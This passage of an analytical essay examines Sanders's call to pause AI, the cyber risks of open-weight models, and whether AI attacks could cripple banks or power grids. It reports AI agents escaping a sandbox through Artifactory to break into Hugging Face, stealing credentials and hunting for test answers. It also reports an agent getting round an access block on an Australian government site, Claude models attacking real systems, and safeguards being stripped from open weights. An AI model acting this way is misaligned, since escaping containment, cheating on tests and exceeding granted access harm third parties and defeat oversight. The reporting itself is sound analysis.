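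Accountability also comes after the damage. A court can order a company to pay for stolen records, but no company could pay for the collapse of international banking. The threat of legal action offers less protection against worse disasters, so Sanders needs the demand in his last sentence more as the potential damage grows.

### A pause and a ban, not a "ban on AI"

In that sentence, Sanders calls on the country to "PAUSE advanced AI and permanently BAN artificial superintelligence". Walker reported that Sanders had made the same two-part demand on X on 3 September, describing superintelligence as a mind "smarter than any human" and able to operate "beyond our control". *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by his Senate office the same day, distinguished the permanent ban from the temporary pause.

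Headlines such as *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) suggest that Sanders wants to ban AI, although the article itself describes both measures correctly. A ban on AI would outlaw the tools Sanders uses for his own research. He has praised AI's value for science and healthcare, most recently in December, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The mistake also makes his position sound less popular than it is, since the polls show much more support for slowing AI than for stopping it.

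The pause Sanders demands could limit how dangerous future open models become, but it would not stop attacks with existing ones, which are part of his complaint. People can keep using weights they have already downloaded, whatever Congress decides about new models.

### The Senate speech of 2 December

Sanders repeated both demands on the Senate floor on Wednesday 2 December. Giella dates the speech to Tuesday, but Sanders's posts announcing it, which Phillips reproduces, are dated Wednesday. Sanders called AI a national emergency that required "IMMEDIATE and bold action from Congress".

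This time he offered more evidence of public support. He told senators that 81% of Americans thought Congress was doing too little to regulate AI and that 70% opposed AI data centres in their communities, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. Voters had also approved 46 of 47 local measures restricting data centres in November. The 81% figure is directly relevant to his bill, but opposition to data centres is weaker evidence, because people may object to a noisy building near their homes without having a view on superintelligence.

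He also pointed to recent outages in banking, air travel and email, and suggested they might be the beginning of "catastrophic breakdowns" in essential services. Giella reported that the Trump administration maintained the outages were not major coordinated cyberattacks. Sanders's example of the OpenAI agent that had broken into Australia's healthcare system was better supported, although it too involved a closed developer's technology.

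Sanders expected some people to call him "an alarmist and anti-innovation, anti-progress". He said he was not a Luddite and conceded that experts' fears about AI might prove misplaced, but he would "rather be safe than sorry". He said he was no expert and relied on people who were, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will drive humanity extinct within a few decades at 10 to 20%.

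According to Mint, Altman told Fortune that a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, and that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and never would. Hinton's estimate covers a longer period. Altman and Sanders would both refuse a risk that large, but Altman thinks his company can avoid it while continuing to build AI, and Sanders does not trust him to judge that risk.

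By December, Sanders and OpenAI agreed even on the need to limit superintelligence. Phillips reported that two days before the speech, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, to be adjusted over time. OpenAI would raise the limit as safeguards improved, whereas Sanders would fix it permanently.

"Safe rather than sorry" is a good rule when caution does little harm and the mistake can't be undone. A long pause would do significant harm if it delayed the medical advances that Sanders himself hopes for, but extinction can't be undone. After most cyberattacks, companies restore their files and hospitals reopen, though some patients may have died in the meantime. The rule therefore supports his proposed ban on superintelligence more than it supports his refusal, in October, to accept the attacks Altman was talking about.

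## How open-weight models change the risk of cyberattack

Altman and Sanders both assume open-weight models will lead to more cyberattacks. The damage depends on how well the models can hack and what attackers could do without them.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer recall the model or see how people use it. It can also never improve the safeguards on copies already in circulation, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

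Users can even remove those safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the effects of that training are stored in the weights, which anyone who has them can change. Anthropic tried this with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released in August by the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai). On two of three sets of harmful requests, the original model refused more than 90%, while Anthropic's altered version refused only 2% or 3% and kept most of its other abilities. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that other developers had published altered versions within days of the launch.

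Anthropic sells closed models, so it gains if open ones look dangerous. But AISI, which doesn't sell models, similarly found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's controls over its closed models. Customers who want its most permissive models for security work have to verify their identity and explain why they need access. Automated systems look for abuse as it happens, and OpenAI checks its records later. If the danger grows, it can reduce a customer's quota or end access, but all these controls depend on OpenAI noticing the abuse.

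Instead of downloading open-weight models, many people pay the developer or a cloud company to run them. These hosts could monitor their customers much as OpenAI does. But when the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack copies of the Firefox browser in a test environment, no host stopped it, and neither did Z.ai.

### How AI makes attacks cheaper

A serious cyberattack used to take a lot of skilled work. An expert might spend weeks finding one useful flaw and writing an exploit for it. AI replaces much of that time with computing that anyone can buy. In one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws, one of them in the Chrome browser, into a working exploit. Kumari reported that this took eight hours and required 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and $20.40 of computing.

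In Epoch AI's more ambitious Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 built a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that they spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, because they first had to build a realistic test environment and experiment with it. A criminal starting from nothing would also have to pay for some of this preparation, but only once. The researchers spent about as much trying to attack Chrome, but failed.

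AI agents also let an attacker try many things quickly. ARTEX, a free program from a Chinese developer, gives a language model hacking tools and divides a break-in into tasks for several agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike said that people hacking by hand usually give up to 40 commands an hour, while attackers using ARTEX sometimes gave more than 1,500.

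Open-weight models are also often cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attack on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs wouldn't help if the model got stuck at the same step every time, and DeepSeek's model made less progress on average than the other two.

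The cheap models may already be good enough at finding flaws. In November the Israeli company A Security planted flaws in test applications and had seven models look for them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws at $0.81 each. The closed models, which included OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, found fewer and cost between $9.54 and $31.85 per flaw. These prices exclude the cost of several parts of a full scan.

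### Why repairs lag behind discovery

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. When Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April, it gave access only to selected organisations that could use it to secure important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisations in this programme, called Project Glasswing, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

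But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Maintainers have to confirm the report, write a correction and check that it breaks nothing else. Then every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its AI has found. In it, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws with a fix and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026), so about 4% had a fix. The ledger may be out of date, and maintainers need time to deal with recent reports, but thousands of known flaws were probably still unfixed.

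The backlog extends well beyond Glasswing. By mid-November, more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, or roughly 1,400, which is about the same share as before. If that share holds while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. Security teams also have to guess which flaws attackers will exploit in order to fix those first.

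Publishing a fix can help attackers, because it shows where the flaw was. Firefox's code is public, and Epoch AI's attacks started from fixes that Mozilla, which develops Firefox, had published but not yet delivered to users. The fastest attack took 12 hours. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, which Ament and colleagues think may be too slow. They suggest that developers keep security fixes private until they can deliver them. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out similar information from Windows updates, so keeping all the code secret offers less protection than it used to.

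### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI measures the gap by finding a closed model that hacks about as well as a given open one and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on short tests of particular skills and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. Across the open models it tested, AISI put the gap at four to seven months, compared with a longer gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

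Estimates for GLM-5.3 are similar. Kumari reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, placed the model about four months behind the best American models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a longer gap using Epoch AI's own index.

In July, shortly after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, AISI and CAISI jointly tested it on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. Many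 real networks would be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route to the target.

A one-in-ten success rate still poses a risk because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). On a real network, though, early failures might alert the defenders.

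K3 was weaker at writing exploits. The institutes gave it 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The best models did so for about 20 of the flaws. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the escape that some reports place in an AISI test environment happened in a separate test by an American company, Frontier Security, which used software that AISI gives away, and K3 did not try to break into other companies' websites.

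About a month later, GLM-5.3 did much better on the same kind of task. Anthropic recorded 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts, close to Mythos Preview's 56. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. It refused none and completed three, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In separate tests of its ability to find flaws in open-source code, memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. High scores on well-known software may therefore overstate how well the model finds flaws in code it has never seen.

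Comparing open models with the best closed ones can be misleading, because few attackers can use the closed models freely. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to vetted organisations, whereas anyone could download GLM-5.3. A criminal who cannot pass an identity check may do best with an open model, even if it is half a year behind the best closed ones.

The lag is more useful to defenders, who get a few months to prepare. In early December, two OpenAI models with their safeguards off broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, Help Net Security reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If the lag stays the same, open-weight models could do the same by mid-2027.

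The gap may widen, because some Chinese developers have begun to limit what they publish. Moonshot left out data related to hacking when it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on 24 October. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The reduction was modest, and K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor.

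Tencent also reduced its newest model's hacking ability, and Alibaba released its latest flagship model without the weights, as Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. China's commerce ministry has proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Since the leading open-weight models come from China, that rule could have more effect than anything Congress does on whether Altman's forecast comes true.

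### Known attacks with open-weight models

Security researchers have documented several attacks in which hackers used models with public weights. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker stole data from South Korean financial companies, including two banks that reported breaches affecting 25,000 and 40,000 people. CrowdStrike found that the attacker ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and also used GLM-5.3, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026). Z.ai had delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August to strengthen its safeguards, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The thefts began about a month after the delay ended. The attacker also used closed models and asked Claude for help finding buyers for the stolen data.

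Later in October, an espionage group linked to China, which CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, again mostly with DeepSeek. Its targets included foreign ministries, telephone companies and American defence firms. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active inside nine of the 200-plus organisations, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The Vanguard USA reported that CrowdStrike had told the news site CyberScoop the group had compromised about 140, but that figure includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. The agent used familiar techniques, such as logging in to a Greek government body with security keys from a 2022 file. The organisation had probably not changed the keys since.

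Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a Chinese hacker whose DeepSeek agent picked targets and attacked them without further instructions. All of the agent's attacks failed. The hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand and succeeded three times, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026).

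TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, estimated in August that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI. The groups favoured DeepSeek because it was cheap and had weak safeguards, The Straits Times reported in *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. TeamT5 had not seen an attack that used Kimi K3 and thought the model was too expensive for hackers to run. This suggests that the most capable open model doesn't necessarily cause the most harm.

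It is less clear that any of these attackers needed the published weights. DeepSeek also sells access to its models online, and the reports on the bank thefts and on Vapor Panda do not establish whether the attackers ran their own copies. If they used DeepSeek's service, the company could have watched their requests and closed their accounts, as the developer of a closed model can. ARTEX also works with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

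Attackers have used open-weight models in several known cases, but hardly any of these clearly depended on downloaded weights. Attacks that depend on downloaded weights may be more common than is known, since no developer can see and report them. TeamT5's researchers could not always tell which model a group had used.

### The summer 2026 dispute over open weights

Kimi K3's launch in July turned these risks into a political argument. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers in Washington about powerful open-weight models. Critics, including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, saw a danger of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Two days later, an industry letter organised by Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, defended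 open weights. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported that it soon had 235 signatories. OpenAI signed late. Warning about a risk is consistent with opposing a ban, and Altman did both again in October.

The letter's main security argument is that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. For example, when Hugging Face investigated the July breach by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on Claude and other closed models misclassified its analysis as an attack and blocked it. The company turned to open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. OpenAI's vetted-access system is meant to solve this problem, but a company under attack may not have time to apply.

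Open weights also let outsiders study a model directly, and AISI depends on them for some of its safety research. A bank can run an open model on its own computers and search its code for flaws without sending that code to another company. A supplier also can't suddenly change or withdraw the model.

Open-weight models help small defenders mostly indirectly. OpenAI says in its plan that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities can't operate advanced security models, so it wants to reach them through security companies. The same hospitals are unlikely to run Kimi K3 on a rack of specialised chips, but they could benefit if a security company used a cheap open model on their behalf.

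The letter also applies Altman's worry about concentrated power to security. If everyone relies on a few closed models, an attacker who breaks into one, or a fault in one that outsiders can't detect, could affect all its users at once. This is a good reason to have several suppliers, probably including some open ones, but it does not show that every open model is safe to publish.

Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous abilities were a public good. Some officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open models. Amodei thought this would protect companies like his from competition without stopping attacks, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

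He asked instead for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would have to be global and include China to work. He also wanted to keep advanced chips out of China and to stop Chinese companies from using the outputs of American models on an industrial scale to train their own.

Amodei disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite was at least as likely. He gave the example of biology, where an attacker might make a virus quickly but a defence could take years. The example applies less well to hacking, since developers can sometimes fix software within days. But the Glasswing backlog supports him to some extent, because it shows that finding flaws doesn't by itself make anyone safer. A new tool for finding flaws helps attackers as soon as they have it, while defenders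 still have to repair and update their systems. Ament and colleagues, who showed how cheaply an open model could attack Firefox, made no claim about which side open models help more overall.

Moonshot's filtering and Z.ai's delay show that developers can change or postpone a model without abandoning open release. But Amodei was asking for outside examiners, and neither company had to satisfy one. A testing law could also entrench big companies, as Sacks fears, if every small developer had to pay for testing. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. That would answer much of the objection if the threshold depended on what a model can do rather than who made it.

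Leaders of other companies also published plans that month. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a federally supervised, industry-funded body to test models before release. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that spreading powerful AI widely would protect people from control by a few companies and governments. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to help develop international tools for slowing automated AI development. It had 1,324 signatures, including Amodei's, by the time Willison wrote about it.

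### Altman's forecast of a wave

The attacks reported since the summer fit Altman's prediction of a wave of cybersecurity problems. CrowdStrike saw about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month was over, according to The Vanguard USA. One company's figures over two months are weak evidence of a trend, and CrowdStrike may have become better at recognising these attacks. But Google's security researchers have also seen several groups, including criminals who extort money, use ARTEX since late August, iTnews reported.

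Closed models also contribute to the wave of attacks, although Altman's remark might suggest that it comes only from open ones. Attackers have combined DeepSeek with Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, choosing whichever model was cheap or would carry out the request. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said that hackers want Western models but need much more effort to get around their safeguards. If open models disappeared, some attackers would make that effort and others would give up or work more slowly, but nobody has measured how many would do each.

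The known attacks have also been less severe than the disasters Sanders described. Attackers stole customer data and spied on governments, which can do lasting harm, but caused no blackouts or bank collapses. People still directed the most successful attacks. A Google researcher told iTnews there was no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement.

ARTEX's developer withdrew the program in October because people were misusing it. Copies are still in circulation, including a commercial edition.

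## Could AI cause the disasters Sanders named?

Each disaster in Sanders's post begins with AI models breaking into computers. AI models did that repeatedly in 2026, sometimes without anyone telling them to. Whether a break-in can ruin the banks, close hospitals or cause a reactor meltdown depends mostly on how those systems fail and how quickly people can restore them.

### AI break-ins in 2026

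The most serious known break-in by AI agents is still the one at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, it began as a routine test of how well two models could find and exploit software flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model, trained to be highly persistent, that OpenAI never planned to release. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on a sandbox, a test environment cut off from the internet, to contain them.

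The sandbox let agents fetch software packages through a program called Artifactory, which could itself reach the internet. From 8 July, they exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to get out. They then went looking for the answers to their test, which were likely to be on Hugging Face. One agent found 14 users' login credentials and left them in Artifactory for other agents. Another uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secret keys when they processed it. Less than 13 hours after first running code on one server, the agents had administrator access to several groups of servers.

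The agents downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. The known harm was this theft and a long clean-up. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company noticed the intrusion with the help of AI and reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. In May they had started leaving each other notes in Artifactory, and some agents had reached the internet. When a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents crashed Artifactory on 4 July, and OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing three days later. It connected its agents with the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. This delay is stronger evidence for Sanders's fear of losing control than the damage is. OpenAI's report adds that the safeguards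 on its public products would have detected the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company has since begun to check its agents' written reasoning more closely.

The Australian break-in happened earlier, on 18 June, but came to light later. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines, as part of another internal test, when it was blocked from some information on a government website. The agent got around the restriction, read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the agency on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, by emailing a public mailbox. Three other Australian agencies may also have been affected.

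Sanders exaggerated when he told the Senate that an OpenAI agent had broken into Australia's healthcare system. The agent hacked a government website, which The Straits Times' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June* called the first known case of an AI agent doing so. The site publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* describes its contents as non-sensitive. Investigators had found no sign that the agent reached personal information or the agency's wider network.

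One day before that break-in, AI agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a website of the US Department of Education while looking for school statistics. They also tried a basic SQL injection, which slips database commands into a field meant for ordinary input. It failed, and the department found no effect on its website or databases. The research lab Transluce, which discovered the attempt, noticed that the agents seemed to be answering a question from a public test of AI research skills. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) reported that the agents appeared to come from OpenAI. But Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that Transluce said it could not confidently attribute the attempt to the company.

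The figure of more than 100 affected organisations counts those that OpenAI had told about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. The Greek site Dnews went further and wrote that agents had broken into or damaged them all. OpenAI had said a few days earlier that a notice did not necessarily mean a security incident, and that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research on public web pages. OpenAI still considered Hugging Face the worst case.

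Anthropic's agents, by contrast, reached outside systems because someone had set up their test environment wrongly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the real internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers download code. In a follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had found no case of a model breaking out of its own sandbox to reach outside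 systems. The company now runs a program that blocks such attempts and alerts a person.

Even AISI lost control of one of its tests. It disclosed that agents in a routine hacking evaluation had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. Such an attack tampers with software that others will install, and is one of the few ways a single break-in can spread to thousands of organisations. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra pursued supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

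All the models investigators have identified in these cases were closed, unlike the open ones Altman was talking about. Because the research model was closed, OpenAI was able to stop training and running it and everything derived from it on 25 July. An open-weight model given a hard task in a badly built sandbox could escape in the same way, and its developer might never find out.

People using AI have caused more disruption than the runaway agents have. In late November, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took its online benefits and pension services offline after a cyberattack. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the speed and nature of the activity pointed to AI tools, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026) reported that the online platform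 for universal credit, which millions of people receive, came back after six days, while other services were still down. The department kept paying benefits throughout. The government has not said which tools the attackers used, so IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* warns against treating the government's assessment as a finished forensic finding.

Hackers also attacked software that supermarkets across Europe use, and British meat suppliers' fridges warmed up. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said Iran had used a Chinese AI model to knock out refrigeration at French supermarkets, but Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) notes that he offered no evidence about the model. Hackers can clearly spoil food remotely, but no one has proved that AI helped them do it in these attacks.

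### Tests on simulated networks

AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and had expected no model released in 2026 to beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network has separate sections for office work, administration and research, each with its own accounts and permissions. Unlike the range that Kimi K3 faced, it has no planted route for the attacker to find. The models started without a password and had to take control of the research section.

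Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the Hugging Face attack, never solved it. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. Twelve runs are not many, but if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score.

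The test conditions helped the models considerably. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network or responding to alarms. A standard Windows protection for passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in a router's settings also let the models pose as computers inside the network, so they skipped breaking in through its outer machines. Help Net Security adds that, unlike most companies' networks, this one was small and had no cloud services. The result is strong evidence that AI can take over a well-protected network from a foothold inside it, but much weaker evidence that AI can gain that foothold or escape the notice of human defenders.

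Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He also thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could take over some British company networks by themselves. Many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

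A company network does not control a power station, and AISI has a separate range, Cooling Tower, that simulates industrial control systems. Anthropic's Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but AISI found that the attempt showed little about how well the model could attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary computers. A newer version of the model then completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI's ranges did not penalize models for setting off alarms at the time, whereas an alarm in a real plant may lead an engineer to disconnect the attacker.

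Tests on real products also suggest limits to AI's hacking ability. Irregular had GPT-6 Astra look for unknown flaws in software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's report, says the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

### Banks

A disaster counts as "shown" if it has happened or been reproduced in a realistic test, "plausible" if each necessary step has happened separately, and "unsupported" if nobody has demonstrated an essential step. These grades apply to December 2026 and could change quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in July, had never beaten one network that its successors were beating every time by December.

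Sanders wrote of AI models hacking "the international banking system", which consists of many separate systems. Each bank keeps its own records of customers' accounts. Banks send one another payment instructions through Swift, a messaging network, and settle large payments through systems that central banks run, such as Fedwire in the United States. An attacker who shut down Swift would delay many payments but wouldn't erase anyone's savings.

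The 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank shows how this separation works. Hackers, whom American prosecutors later linked to North Korea, used the bank's own Swift connection to order transfers of $951 million from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They had full control of the victim's computers but couldn't control the checks at other banks, which blocked or questioned most of the orders. About $101 million went out, of which $20 million soon came back.

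AI makes the early part of such a theft much easier. The FBI has seen attackers using ARTEX go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. The South Korean thefts showed that AI can help steal customer records, but stealing records is very different from stopping banks from paying one another.

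When payment systems stop, operators usually restart them within hours. International standards call for the most important systems to recover within two hours and settle all payments by the end of the day. In February 2025 a hardware fault stopped the eurozone's main settlement system for much of a working day. Payments arrived late, but no banking crisis followed. In November 2023 the American arm of China's largest bank was hit by ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The American arm reportedly sent trading details to other firms by messenger on a USB stick, and the market for American government bonds kept working.

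A longer failure at one big bank would be more dangerous. In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2020), the New York Fed economists Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee modelled a day when one of the five most active American banks could receive payments but not send them. They estimated that this would significantly affect 38% of the banking network on average, because money would pile up at that bank while others ran short. A technical failure need not become a panic, largely because central banks can lend to the banks that run short.

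A global breakdown would require many banks to fail at once. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI agent attacks 100 banks and has a 2% chance of disabling each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that it disables at least one is 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), but the chance that it disables ten or more is under one in 10,000. The assumption of independence matters more than the 2%, and it may not hold because banks share software and suppliers. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, including many at banks. The crash was an accident and the company was eager to fix it, but it still took days to clear up. AI that finds flaws in widely used software could help an attacker do something similar deliberately.

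The hardest attack to recover from would quietly alter a bank's records for weeks, so that the backups were wrong too. Restoring the system from them within two hours would bring back false balances. But most payments between banks appear in both banks' books, and staff routinely compare them, so the attacker would have to falsify many institutions' records consistently.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI could make cyberattackers more capable, though it expected AI to help defenders as well. An attack could plausibly cause a banking crisis lasting several days in one country. But nobody has shown that an attacker, with or without AI, could disable enough banks at once, and for long enough, to cause the global breakdown Sanders described.

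### Power and hospitals

Hackers have already caused blackouts. On 23 December 2015 a group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. The attackers had entered the companies' networks months earlier by emailing infected documents to employees. They stole passwords, learned how the control rooms worked and then remotely took over operators' computers to open circuit breakers. They also wiped computers and flooded one company's phone lines so customers could not report the outage. Crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, in most places within six hours. A year later the same group blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour.

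AI could shorten the months of preparation. AI models are now good at writing convincing emails, stealing passwords and moving from one machine to another, and Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower suggests that they can sometimes operate industrial equipment too. According to AFCEA's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, already uses Claude to reproduce complex attacks quickly and cheaply so that infrastructure operators can prepare for them.

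Keeping the power off is harder than cutting it. Electricity companies use different equipment, so a method that works at one may fail at the next. Engineers can also disconnect their computers and operate the switches by hand, as the Ukrainians did, though this might be harder for a highly automated company. An attacker who destroyed equipment could cause a longer outage, because replacing a large transformer can take a year or more. In 2007 researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by opening and closing its circuit breakers at the wrong moments. Nobody has destroyed enough equipment by hacking to keep a region without power for weeks.

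A long blackout would kill people. In 2003, a software fault in an Ohio control room helped cause a blackout that cut power to about 50 million people in North America, most of them for less than two days. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated in *Lights Out* that the blackout led to about 90 additional deaths in New York City. Hospitals have emergency generators, which normally start within seconds and can run for days if fuel keeps arriving, but people who depend on medical equipment at home usually have much less protection.

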